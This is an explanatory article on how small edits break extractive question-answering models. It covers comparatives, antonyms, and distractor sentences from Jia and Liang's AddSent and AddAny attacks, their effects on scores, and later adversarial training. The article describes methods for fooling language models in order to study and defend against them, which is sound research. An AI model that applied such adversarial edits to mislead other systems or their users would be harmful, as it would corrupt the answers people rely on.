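# How small changes of wording break extractive question-answering models: comparatives, antonyms, intensifiers and distractor sentences

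## How span models answer, and what a change of wording tests

Extractive question answering means answering a question by copying a stretch of text, called a span, from a given passage. Given the sentence "Anna Berg is taller than Tom" and the question "Who is taller?", a model for this task, or span model, should return "Anna Berg". By the end of 2018, the best span models scored above the human reference on the best-known benchmark. Yet span models can fail on far simpler text when someone reverses a comparative, swaps a word for its opposite, adds a degree word or inserts an irrelevant sentence. To interpret such a failure, we need to know how the model picks its span, and whether and how the edit should have changed the right answer.

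### From scores to a span

Many of the models in later experiments follow a design from *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the encoder of that name. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It joins the question and passage into one sequence, with a separator token between them, and marks which of the two each token belongs to. The encoder is a neural network that turns each token i into a list of numbers, the vector Tᵢ, and can use information from all the other tokens to do so. Because the encoder processes the question and passage together, the vector for "Anna" can change with the question.

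To make a span model out of this encoder, training adds only two new vectors, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. The dot product S · Tᵢ is the start score of token i, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

P(start = i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σₖ exp(S · Tₖ)

The formula for the end is the same with E in place of S. A span from token i to token j has the score S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ, and the model returns the highest-scoring span in which j is not smaller than i. Here are some invented scores for "Who is taller?":

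| Token | Anna | Berg | is | taller | than | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start score | 4.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| End score | 1.5 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 3.5 |

Six tokens allow 21 valid spans. "Anna Berg" has the highest score, 4.0 + 4.0 = 8.0. The whole sentence comes second with 4.0 + 3.5 = 7.5, and "Tom" alone scores 6.5. A span starting at "Tom" and ending at "Berg" would score 7.0, but the model discards it because the end comes before the start. The softmax gives "Anna" a 69% probability of being the start and "Tom" 25%.

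Training raises the probability the model assigns to the correct start and end of the answer. The model chooses the span with the highest total score, and no step checks whether the passage supports it. If the question becomes "Who is shorter?", only one word of the input differs, but the encoder recomputes every vector. To answer correctly, the model must now score "Tom" above "Anna Berg". The architecture allows that reversal, but whether it happens depends on whether training has tied "shorter" to the other side of the comparison.

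### SQuAD and its two scores

Much of this work uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, introduced in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). The researchers sampled 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. The researchers urged workers to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting from the paragraph in the web form. In this first edition, which most papers use as version 1.1, every question has an answer span in its passage.

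Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predictions identical to one of the reference answers, once the scoring script has dropped punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 measures word overlap. It combines precision, the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of reference words that occur in the prediction:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

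Rajpurkar and colleagues mention two human answers that differ only in length, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer one is the reference, a model that answers "monsoon trough" gives two of its four words, not counting "the". Precision is then 2/2, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.67, while exact match (EM) is 0. If the model answers a second question perfectly, its average is 50% EM and 83% F1. When a question has several reference answers, the script keeps the best F1.

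An answer that is slightly too long or too short therefore still gets partial F1 credit, but so do some answers that are plainly wrong. If the correct answer is "Anna Berg", then "Tom Berg" scores 0.5 even though it names the wrong person.

Human scores also need careful interpretation. *BERT* lists leaderboard scores on version 1.1 of 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1 for humans, and 87.4 and 93.2 for the paper's best ensemble (several trained copies combined). The human figure comes from treating one annotator's answer to each question as the prediction and the other annotators' answers as the reference, and most of the mismatches concerned inessential words, as with the monsoon. A score above the human one may partly reflect a closer match to where annotators usually start and end a span. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, say that the figure probably understates human accuracy.

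That paper introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions with no answer in the passage. In the first version, every question had an answer, so a model could pick whichever span seemed most related to the question without checking whether the text implied it. To address this, crowdworkers wrote questions that stay on the paragraph's topic and have a plausible wrong answer in it. For a passage about how the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed the rainforest to spread, a crowdworker asked whose extinction led to the *decline* of rainforests. On such questions, a model scores 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else, under both metrics. About half the test questions are unanswerable, so a model that always abstains gets 48.9 F1.

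*BERT* uses a special token at the front of the sequence to represent "no answer". The model answers only if its best real span outscores that token by more than a threshold, which the developers tune on held-out questions. With a threshold of 0.5, the "Anna Berg" span at 8.0 would pass if the no-answer score were 7.0, but the model would abstain if it were 7.8.

### Shortcuts that a random split leaves in place

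A high score does not show how a model found its spans, because two cues can help it answer many SQuAD questions. The first is answer type, such as a person for "who", a date for "when" or a place for "where". The second is word overlap, since the answer tends to be near words that also appear in the question.

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, illustrate both with the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?". The passage says that building activity occurred in numerous palaces and churches, then lists two palaces and the church, each with its years in brackets. A careful reader finds the answer, 1688–1692, by connecting the two sentences, but a rule that takes the date nearest to "St. Kazimierz Church" finds it too. They examined 50 questions that their own model had answered correctly and judged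 that this rule covered 44. The sample is small and comes from one early model, which may not have used the rule even where the rule fits, but the result shows how little understanding the benchmark requires.

Sometimes the answer type alone is enough to find the answer. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a question that starts with "when" about a paragraph on the Sony Pictures hack that contains a single date. The paper also reports that in 76.3% of the SQuAD development questions, where paragraphs average about five sentences, the answer appears in the sentence that shares the most words with the question (after reducing words to their stems and dropping very common ones). The model still has to find the span inside that sentence, and answer type helps it do so.

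These cues are legitimate. Shared words are good evidence that a sentence is relevant, and *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) notes that people also skim to save effort. The cues mislead a model when they point to a different span than the meaning does.

Researchers usually test a trained model on data it has not seen. For SQuAD, the dataset's creators assigned articles at random to training, development and test sets, so no test question concerns an article from training. This guards against memorised answers but not against shortcuts, because the same kind of worker wrote the questions in every set, under the same instructions, about the same kind of text. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, give the example of football reports with the question "Who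 scored the farthest goal?". If the training reports all state that a player scored a goal from a certain number of metres, a model can answer by picking the name next to the largest number and the word "goal". The same rule works on a random test set because it contains similar reports. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced the CheckList testing method, likewise warn that held-out data often share the biases of the training data.

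The exact-match score alone cannot show whether a model follows the shortcut or reads properly. Suppose the shortcut and a proper reading lead to the same span in 900 of 1,000 test questions. A model that only follows the shortcut gets about 90% exact match, and so does a model that reads properly but misplaces a boundary one time in ten. The two models could be told apart only on the other 100 questions, but the score averages over all 1,000.

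### Edits with a known effect

A perturbation test builds the separating cases on purpose. The tester makes a controlled edit to a passage or question, knowing in advance what it does to the right answer, and compares the model's answers before and after. Suppose the model was right before the edit:

| | Right answer stays the same | Right answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model keeps its answer | correct | overstability |
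| Model changes its answer | oversensitivity | correct, if the new answer is the right one |

A model is oversensitive if it changes its answer after an edit that should not matter. Overstability, which some papers call undersensitivity, is the failure to respond to an edit that changes the meaning. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) contrast text with image recognition, where the classic attack adds noise too faint for people to see and an oversensitive classifier changes its label. In text, changing one word can change what a statement means. Jia and Liang set out to expose models' tendency to treat similar-looking sentences as equivalent, such as "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881".

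A tester needs both columns of the table, because a program that always returned the first name in the passage would pass any number of synonym tests. Fixing one fault may also worsen the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports this for handwritten-digit classifiers, where defences against small pixel changes encouraged the models to ignore changes that altered what the image showed. The result may not hold for span models.

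Four of the word-level terms that recur in these tests are easiest to grasp from made-up cases:

| Term | Text and question | Edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative: a form that ranks two things | "Nadia is more patient than Felix." Who is more patient? | "more" becomes "less" in the passage | Nadia, then Felix |
| Antonym: a word of opposite meaning | "The red box is heavier than the blue box." Which box is heavier? | "heavier" becomes "lighter" in the question | the red box, then the blue box |
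| Synonym: a word of the same meaning | "Omar bought the boat." Who bought the boat? | "bought" becomes "purchased" in the question | Omar both times |
| Intensifier: a word that raises a degree | "Lena is tired. Ivo is somewhat tired." Who is more tired? | "somewhat" becomes "extremely" | Lena, then Ivo |

"Somewhat", which lowers the degree, is a reducer.

The comparative example shows why these cases are hard to pass by shortcut. Nadia and Felix are both people and both appear in the only sentence, so neither answer type nor choosing the best-matching sentence can separate them. The right answer depends on the comparative word. Ray Choudhury and colleagues use the same property in questions about which of two films came out earlier, where replacing "earlier" with "later" changes the right answer to the other film.

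Some of the right answers in the table are more certain than others. If the red box is heavier than the blue one, the blue one must be lighter. But someone a text calls "tired" could be exhausted, so the answer in the intensifier case relies on the assumption that the writer would have said so. The synonym case is also uncertain, because few words are interchangeable in every sentence. Jia and Liang note that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, which is one reason they added a sentence to the original passage instead of editing it.

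A distractor sentence is a sentence added to the passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For example, if the passage is "Anna Berg moved to Oslo in 1990" and the question is "Where did Anna Berg move in 1990?", the distractor could be "Anna Lund moved to Lima in 1991". The right answer is still Oslo, because the new sentence is about a different woman and a different year. Jia and Liang's AddSent procedure generates such sentences from the question.

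A model that switches to "Lima" has changed its answer when the right answer stayed the same, which is oversensitivity by the table above. Jia and Liang nevertheless class the fault as overstability, and the scoring procedure shows why. The added sentence introduces new candidate spans. "Lima" can win only if it scores higher than "Oslo", so the model is scoring the sentence about Anna Lund as though it answered the question. A sentence that did answer it would read "Anna Berg moved to Lima in 1990". The distractor differs from that sentence in surname and year, and the model fails to register those differences. The relevant change in meaning is therefore between these two sentences, while the original passage is unchanged. If the tester had instead added "The harbour freezes in winter" and the model had then dropped "Oslo", no such near-match could explain the error, and oversensitivity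 would be the better name.

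## Distractor sentences: the AddSent experiment

In 2017 the best span model on SQuAD scored 84.7 F1, within seven points of the human reference. Jia and Liang doubted that models had come this close by understanding what they read, so they tested them with distractor sentences. One passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. The BiDAF ensemble, a strong model of the time, answered "John Elway". When the researchers added a sentence to the end of the passage saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the model answered "Jeff Dean" instead.

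The added sentence has the wrong man, the wrong event and a number that isn't an age. It shares the words "quarterback" and "Bowl" with the question, and its two numbers are each one away from those in the question.

### Accuracy under attack

The ordinary score of a model f is its average F1 over a test set D, in which each example consists of a passage p, a question q and a right answer a. If v stands for the model's F1 on one example, the score is

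Acc(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v((p, q, a), f)

Adversarial accuracy has the same form, except that a function A, the adversary, first rewrites each example:

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

The adversary A takes the model f as an input because it may query f and choose the edit that lowers the model's score the most. Suppose a question has five candidate edits, and the model answers perfectly after four of them and wrongly after the fifth. The model's average score over the five is 0.8, but the adversary returns the fifth edit, so the model scores 0 for that question.

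An adversary without limits could reduce any model's score to zero by writing falsehoods into the passage, so Jia and Liang set two conditions. The new example must be valid, meaning that a person who read the new passage would still judge the given answer correct, and it must be close to the original example. They define "close" loosely, but all their adversaries keep the question, the answer and the original passage and only append text. The new example is therefore valid if the appended text doesn't contradict the right answer, and they call such text compatible.

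AddSent adds the distractor sentence at the end of the passage. This choice was somewhat arbitrary, but readers expect a paragraph's first sentence to state its topic, and a distractor in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

### How AddSent builds a sentence

AddSent, the main adversary, works in four steps. Jia and Liang illustrate them with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?".

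1. A program changes what the question asks about. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". It replaces names and numbers with a nearby word in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together, so "ABC" becomes "NBC". If the program finds nothing to change, it returns the original example.
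2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the right one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and assigned one stock answer to each by hand. For people it is "Jeff Dean". The right answer to the television question is a proper noun that the tagging software did not recognise as a named entity, and the stock answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
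4. Five crowdworkers independently repair the sentence, which gives up to five versions. Three more workers filter out versions that are ungrammatical or incompatible with the right answer.

AddSent then runs the model on the passage with each surviving version added and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If no version survives, AddSent leaves the original example unchanged.

The finished sentence exploits both of the SQuAD shortcuts, word overlap and answer type. Step 1 keeps it compatible with the correct answer, since a claim about NBC and foreign distribution doesn't contradict the facts about ABC and domestic distribution. The stock answers are a weakness if the sentences are used for training, because a model can learn to reject "Jeff Dean" without improving at reading comprehension.

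AddOneSent is a simpler version that adds one of the approved sentences at random. It never queries the model, so every model gets the same text.

### Searching for harmful gibberish

A third adversary, AddAny, ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and revises them one position at a time. For each position, it draws 20 common words, adds all the words of the question, and tries each candidate. It keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1, which is the average F1 over all possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

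The probabilities matter because they let the search detect small steps. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and spreads the rest over answers that share no words with it, so its expected F1 is 0.7. If a new word lowers the 70% to 60%, the expected F1 falls to 0.6 and the search has made progress, although the model still returns the right answer and its actual F1 is 1.

AddAny goes through all ten word positions up to six times, adding four starting sequences after the third round, and stops once the model's top answer shares no words with the right one. The resulting sequences are nonsense, full of words from the question. No one filters them for compatibility with the right answer, but Jia and Liang inspected 100 cases in which AddAny had made the BiDAF ensemble fail and found none that contradicted it.

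AddCommon runs the same search without the question's words, using only the 1,000 most frequent words in a standard corpus of English.

### The scores

Jia and Liang developed the adversaries on two neural span models from 2016, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, each as a single model and as an ensemble. They tested on 1,000 random questions from the SQuAD development set. Averaged over the four systems, the results were:

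| Adversary | Added text | What it needs from the model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | nothing | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | a random approved sentence | nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | the worst of up to five approved sentences | its answers | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | ten common words | its answer probabilities | 46.1 |
| AddAny | ten common words or question words | its answer probabilities | 6.7 |

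AddAny and AddCommon differ only in whether the candidate words include the question's words, and this changes the models' scores by almost 40 points. This gap is the most direct evidence in the experiment that word overlap draws these models to a piece of text, because AddAny's sequences contain little else that could draw them.

Because adversaries tuned on four systems might exploit quirks of those four, Jia and Liang also ran AddSent on twelve published models they had not used during development. Average F1 across all sixteen fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The ReasoNet ensemble, which scored highest of the sixteen on ordinary SQuAD, fell from 81.1 to 39.4.

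The ranking changed too. Dynamic Chunk Reader was almost 11 points behind the BiDAF ensemble on SQuAD but more than 3 points ahead of it on AddSent. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best on AddSent, with about 46 F1. Jia and Liang suggest, but did not test, that this is because one of the model's layers compares distant parts of the passage, which may help it gather all the evidence for the right answer.

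### Do people fall for it too?

If the added sentences also misled people, the fall in scores would be weak evidence about the models. Jia and Liang had three crowdworkers answer the question for each original and altered passage by copying text from it, then took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original passages, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent.

Much of the 13-point fall in the human score on AddSent comes from the scoring. AddSent counts the worst result over up to five versions of a passage, and a different group of people may answer each version. If each group slips on a random 5% of questions, the chance that at least one of five groups slips on a given question is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even if all five read the same unaltered passage. A trained model normally gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input, so it doesn't accumulate random errors in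 this way.

AddOneSent is the fairer measure of how much the sentences mislead people, because it gives them one attempt per question. People's scores fell by 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen models' scores fell by an average of 28.8 points to 46.6.

When people answered a question correctly at first but wrongly after AddSent added a distractor sentence, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from that sentence. The rest were mistakes about the original text.

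Jia and Liang also read 100 randomly chosen AddSent failures of the BiDAF ensemble to check the added sentences. They found seven minor grammar errors and one sentence that could pass for an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which hardly changed the meaning. One such sentence in 100 is too few to explain the size of the fall in the model's score.

### Where the wrong answers came from

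Jia and Liang analyzed errors only on questions that a model had answered exactly right before the attack. In 96.6% of the cases where one of the four main models then failed, its answer was a span in the added sentence.

Of the single BiDAF model's wrong answers, 5.0% were longer than 29 words, the length of the longest right answer in the SQuAD development set. BiDAF predicts the start and end of a span independently, so it can place the start in the original text and the end in the distractor, then return everything in between. Match-LSTM has a similar structure but includes a rule against very long answers.

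In the 100 failures that they examined by hand, Jia and Liang also counted what the program or the crowdworkers had changed:

| Change from the question | Failures (of 100) |
|---|---|
| A name | 75 |
| A word replaced by its antonym | 33 |
| A number or date | 17 |
| Something else, introduced by crowdworkers | 7 |

The counts add up to more than 100 because one sentence can contain several changes. By these counts, AddSent mostly tests whether a model can tell names apart, and antonyms play a smaller part. The counts do not show which kind of change misleads a model most often, because that would require the same breakdown for the questions where the model was not misled. Names may have the highest count because SQuAD questions contain so many of them.

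Some of the failures are hard to justify under any interpretation. For example, when the question was how Kenya curbs corruption and the added sentence said only that Tanzania is curbing corruption, the model answered "corruption".

Long questions were easier to attack. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of those on which the BiDAF ensemble stayed correct, but 11.8% of those on which it failed. AddSent has to change at least one word of the question. A long question still has many other words for the distractor to share, but in a short one the change may remove the only word that made the distractor look relevant.

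Word overlap could also protect a model. When the ensemble stayed correct, the question shared four consecutive words with the original passage 41.5% of the time, against 21.0% when it failed. If the sentence with the right answer closely matches the question, the distractor has stronger competition. Both patterns are consistent with a model that scores spans largely by how well the surrounding words match the question. They are correlations, though, and other differences between long and short questions could contribute.

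### Transfer between models

To test whether an attack exploits a fault that many models share or a peculiarity of one, Jia and Liang gave each of the four main models the passages that an adversary had selected to fool another.

Sentences that AddSent selected against one model were more likely than randomly chosen ones to mislead another. The single BiDAF model scored 34.3 F1 on the sentences selected against it and 40.3 on those selected against the single Match-LSTM model, compared with 45.7 on randomly chosen sentences.

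AddAny's word sequences transferred poorly between models. Those tuned against the single Match-LSTM model left it with 7.6 F1, but BiDAF still scored 57.1 on them, and even the Match-LSTM ensemble, which combines models of the same design, scored 54.1. Ten nonsense words can bring down almost any of these models, but the words that work mostly differ from model to model. A later model's score on AddAny passages from an earlier search is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a search of its own. *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025), a comparison of training methods, reports 84.4 F1 on AddAny passages for the base version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with improved pretraining. That score is high, but AddAny is at full strength only when it can query the model being tested.

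### Later span models on AddSent

AddSent suffers less from this problem, and researchers have kept using its sentences. The BERT generation of models did better on them, although papers disagree about how much. *QAInfomax* (2019) reports 51.0 F1 on AddSent for the base version of BERT, while *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020) reports 39.2 for its BERT model, barely above the 2017 average. RoBERTa did better again, both in its large version, which *InfoBERT* (2020) tested, and in its base version, for which Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*, give results. All the later models in this table had ordinary fine-tuning without distractor sentences:

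| Source | Model | SQuAD F1 | AddSent F1 | AddOneSent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang, 2017 | average of sixteen | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| *QAInfomax*, 2019 | BERT-base | – | 51.0 | 63.4 |
| *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, 2020 | BERT | 87.8 | 39.2 | 52.6 |
| *InfoBERT*, 2020 | RoBERTa-large | 93.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 | RoBERTa-base | 91.5 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
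| *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, 2025 | RoBERTa-base | 89.9 | 71.1 | – |
| *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, 2025 | RoBERTa-large | 92.4 | 77.7 | – |

The two AddSent scores for RoBERTa-base are 11 points apart, although the model with the higher AddSent score did slightly worse on SQuAD. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since the score in the 2025 paper varied by only about 0.8 points between runs. One possible cause is the scoring rule, because averaging over all versions of a passage gives a higher score than counting only the worst version. Since scores for the same model can differ this much between papers, small differences between papers mean little.

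On AddOneSent, RoBERTa-large lost 12.9 points from its SQuAD score. This was less than half the 2017 models' average loss, but well above the 3.4 points that people lost.

Models that score higher on SQuAD also tend to score higher on AddSent. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compares the two scores across a large collection of models. Each additional point of F1 on SQuAD goes with about 1.5 points on AddSent, so the gap narrows as models improve. But two models with the same SQuAD score can handle distractors quite differently, because SQuAD scores explain only 73% of the variation in AddSent scores, compared with 99% on newly collected questions about Wikipedia and 97% on questions about New York Times articles.

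This complicates any claim that a training method improves robustness. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) acknowledges that its best model did well on AddSent largely because it did well on ordinary SQuAD. Its method, adversarial training, slightly changes the vectors that represent the input words, in the direction that increases the model's error, and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. It needs no distractor sentences. KAR, a model that draws on WordNet, the database that supplies AddSent's antonyms, had the smallest gap in that comparison.

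Later results are more convincing. Yang and colleagues used a variant of adversarial training that applies the same change to every occurrence of a word in the passage, and likewise in the question. RoBERTa-base gained 0.8 points on SQuAD and 5.0 on AddSent, more than the one or two points expected from the general trend. *InfoBERT*, which limits how much information about each input word the model's internal vectors carry, raised RoBERTa-large from 72.9 to 78.5 on AddSent but left its SQuAD score at 93.5, so better ordinary performance can't explain the gain.

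Newer encoders still lose points on the 2017 sentences. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) measured 85.5% exact match on SQuAD and 68.9% on AddSent for ELECTRA-base, which is about the size of BERT-base. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table above because they are exact match and the scoring also seems to differ. Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 questions, but the 2026 paper's breakdown by question type covers 3,194 items, probably because it counts each version of a passage separately.

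Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also attribute only 20.7% of a smaller ELECTRA model's errors to distractors, far below the 96.6% Jia and Liang reported in 2017. The two percentages cover different sets of errors. Jia and Liang looked only at answers that were exactly right before the attack, whereas the 2026 count includes every error, including the 30.6% that were partial matches such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos". Many of these partial matches would have been errors even without an added sentence.

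Other distractors can lower scores more than the 2017 set did. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, tested span models on a variant called AddSentDiverse from TextFlint, a toolkit of text transformations. DeBERTa, another BERT successor, fell from 93.7 to 46.4 F1, and BERT fell from 87.1 to 32.5. When a program writes the distractors and nobody filters them, some may be garbled or may even answer the question, so faulty distractors may account for part of the drop.

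### Distractors in other forms

The weakness also affects models that choose from a list of answers rather than select spans. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, adapted AddSent to an exam-style dataset with four answer options per question. They altered each question much as Jia and Liang had, attached one of the wrong options, and inserted the result at a random place in the passage. Each passage received two such sentences. In a story where Everett tries to persuade Mr. Hanson to pay for a skateboard park, one added sentence describes Zimmerman trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison from building an art centre, which is one of the wrong options.

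BERT-large's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 25.5%, about what random guessing would give with four options. ALBERT, the strongest of the four models tested, fell from 86.0% to 69.2%. Human annotators correctly answered 89.8% of a sample of 50 altered questions, and Si and colleagues traced the annotators' mistakes to misreadings of the original text. Since the distractor sentences could appear anywhere, the attack does not depend on placing them at the end of the passage.

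The passage itself can supply the distractor. In a 2022 contest, teams wrote questions to mislead a span model without changing the passages. The winning entry, described in *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee et al., 2022), produced a model error rate of 62% before final validation. That figure covers several strategies, including questions that need arithmetic or have confusing grammar, but the team found that using distractors of the same type as the right answer was among the easiest and most successful. These distractors worked best when the passage mentioned many candidates of that type and the right one was not prominent.

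One passage described two kinds of dust belt around stars. Wide belts have radii of over 50 astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and narrow belts have radii of 20 to 30 units and relatively sharp boundaries. The team asked how to classify a belt with a radius between 80 and 90 units and relatively sharp boundaries. The model matched the phrase "relatively sharp boundaries" and answered "narrow belts".

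## Training on distractor sentences

Ordinary SQuAD passages rarely penalise a model for choosing a sentence just because it resembles the question. The obvious remedy is to add distractors to the training data, which Jia and Liang tried with the single BiDAF model. They used the AddSent program's raw output, including its grammar errors, because paying crowdworkers to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much. They trained one model from scratch on the original passages plus copies with a distractor at the end, and a control model on the originals alone.

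The retrained model scored twice as high on AddSent and lost less than a point on SQuAD. Jia and Liang then created a variant of the test, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the start of the passage and uses different stock answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

| Test (F1) | Control | Retrained on distractors |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
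| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Moving a sentence about the wrong quarterback, or changing his name, doesn't make it relevant to the question. The control model scored about the same on AddSent and AddSentMod, so AddSentMod is no harder in itself. Yet the retrained model's advantage over the control fell from 35.6 points on AddSent to 4.9 on AddSentMod. Jia and Liang concluded that the retrained model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject AddSent's usual fake answers.

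The model trained on distractors probably learned to discount the last sentence only when it also looked like a distractor, perhaps because of its stock answer or clumsy grammar. Some ordinary passages have the answer in the last sentence, so a model that always ignored it would probably have lost more than 0.7 points on SQuAD. AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and the fake answers, so we can't tell from its score how much each cue mattered.

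### Varying the position and the fake answer

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested the two cues separately. They used an extended BiDAF, one of the best single models on SQuAD at the start of 2018. Their procedure, AddSentDiverse, inserts each distractor at a random place in the passage. It also picks the fake answer at random from all SQuAD training answers of the right type, so a fake location can be any place in that pool instead of always "Chicago".

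They compared three versions of the model. The first trained on SQuAD alone, and the other two on data in which distractor passages made up 20%:

| Test (F1) | SQuAD only | With AddSent | With AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no distractor | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| Distractor at the end (AddSent) | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| Distractor at the start | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| Distractor at a random place | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
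| At the start, new fake answers (AddSentMod) | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

Training on AddSent made the model depend heavily on the distractor's position, which had little effect on the model that had never trained on distractors. Moving the distractor from the end to the start lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. When the distractor was in a random position, 77% of this model's errors were still spans inside it.

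Training on AddSentDiverse removed most of this dependence. The model's four distractor scores are within 1.5 points of each other, but its score on AddSent's own format fell by 2.6 points.

Wang and Bansal also used the position of the training distractors to predict where a model would be weak. They reasoned that a model can learn how far distractors usually are from the start of a passage and from its end. A distractor that is always the sixth sentence will often be the last one, since SQuAD passages are short, so the model should remain vulnerable at the start. A distractor that is always the third sentence should produce a smaller imbalance. The results matched:

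| Distractor position in training | F1, distractor at the end | F1, distractor at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Always first | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Always third | 75.47 | 72.79 |
| Always sixth | 77.73 | 64.42 |
| Always last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| In the middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

The third part of their remedy deals with antonyms, which AddSent uses to change the question. Word vectors learned from context often fail to separate opposites, because "domestic" and "foreign" occur in similar sentences. Wang and Bansal therefore gave the model two extra inputs for each word in the passage and question. One indicates whether the other text contains a WordNet synonym of the word, and the second indicates whether it contains a WordNet antonym. If the question asks about domestic television and the distractor mentions foreign television, the antonym indicator marks both words.

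| Training data | Synonym and antonym indicators | SQuAD F1 | AddSent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | no | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| SQuAD only | yes | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| With AddSentDiverse | no | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| With AddSentDiverse | yes | 84.49 | 78.91 |

The indicators raise the AddSent score by about two points with or without distractor training, so Wang and Bansal's scores don't support their claim that the indicators improve robustness only in combination with it. The difference is clearer on ordinary SQuAD, where distractor training lowered the score by 1.2 points and adding the indicators recovered 1.0 of them.

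They found that 88 of the final model's errors on AddSent were on questions it also got wrong without a distractor. In another 46 cases, the model chose a span inside the distractor. Most of these distractors either contained swapped names, which the indicators do not address, or were malformed and did answer the question.

All of these tests use distractor sentences from one generator. High scores across different positions and fake answers rule out shortcuts based on either, but the model may rely on how these sentences resemble the question.

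### Several distractors in one passage

*Power in Numbers* (Marcus, 2024) varied the number of distractors, using GPT-3.5-Turbo to write five for each SQuAD question. The experiments used ELECTRA-small, an encoder with 14 million parameters. A model trained on passages with one distractor at the end scored 84.2 F1 on that format, but 34.4 when tested with two distractors at the end and 24.1 with one at the start. On every test with distractors at the start, it scored lower than a model trained without distractors.

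Models trained on four or five distractors per passage did much better. They scored above 75 F1 with zero to five distractors at the end of the passage, and above 70 with two or more at the start. But with a single distractor at the start, they scored below 40. Marcus could not explain this. The models may have learned two cues, the position at the end and the presence of several similar sentences, and a single distractor at the start has neither.

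The distractors are less reliable than AddSent's, because Marcus rejected them only when the model that wrote them returned the wrong number of sentences or included the right answer. In a sample of 100 errors by the model without distractor training, 29 involved sentences that kept some of the question's nouns. One question asked what committees in the Scottish Parliament are, compared to other systems, and the added sentence said that they are "like elephants in the African savannah". This sentence literally answers the question, and a reader can dismiss it only by knowing that it is absurd, so training on such sentences may teach a model to reject a literal answer.

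### Beyond the familiar distractors

Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, checked whether training on AddSentDiverse helps with edits that the model has not seen. They used RoBERTa-base and SQuAD 2.0:

| Edit in the test (F1) | SQuAD only | With AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|
| Two distractors at random places | 45.31 | 76.52 |
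| Synonyms in the sentence with the answer | 71.97 | 77.28 |
| Paraphrased question | 43.67 | 45.23 |
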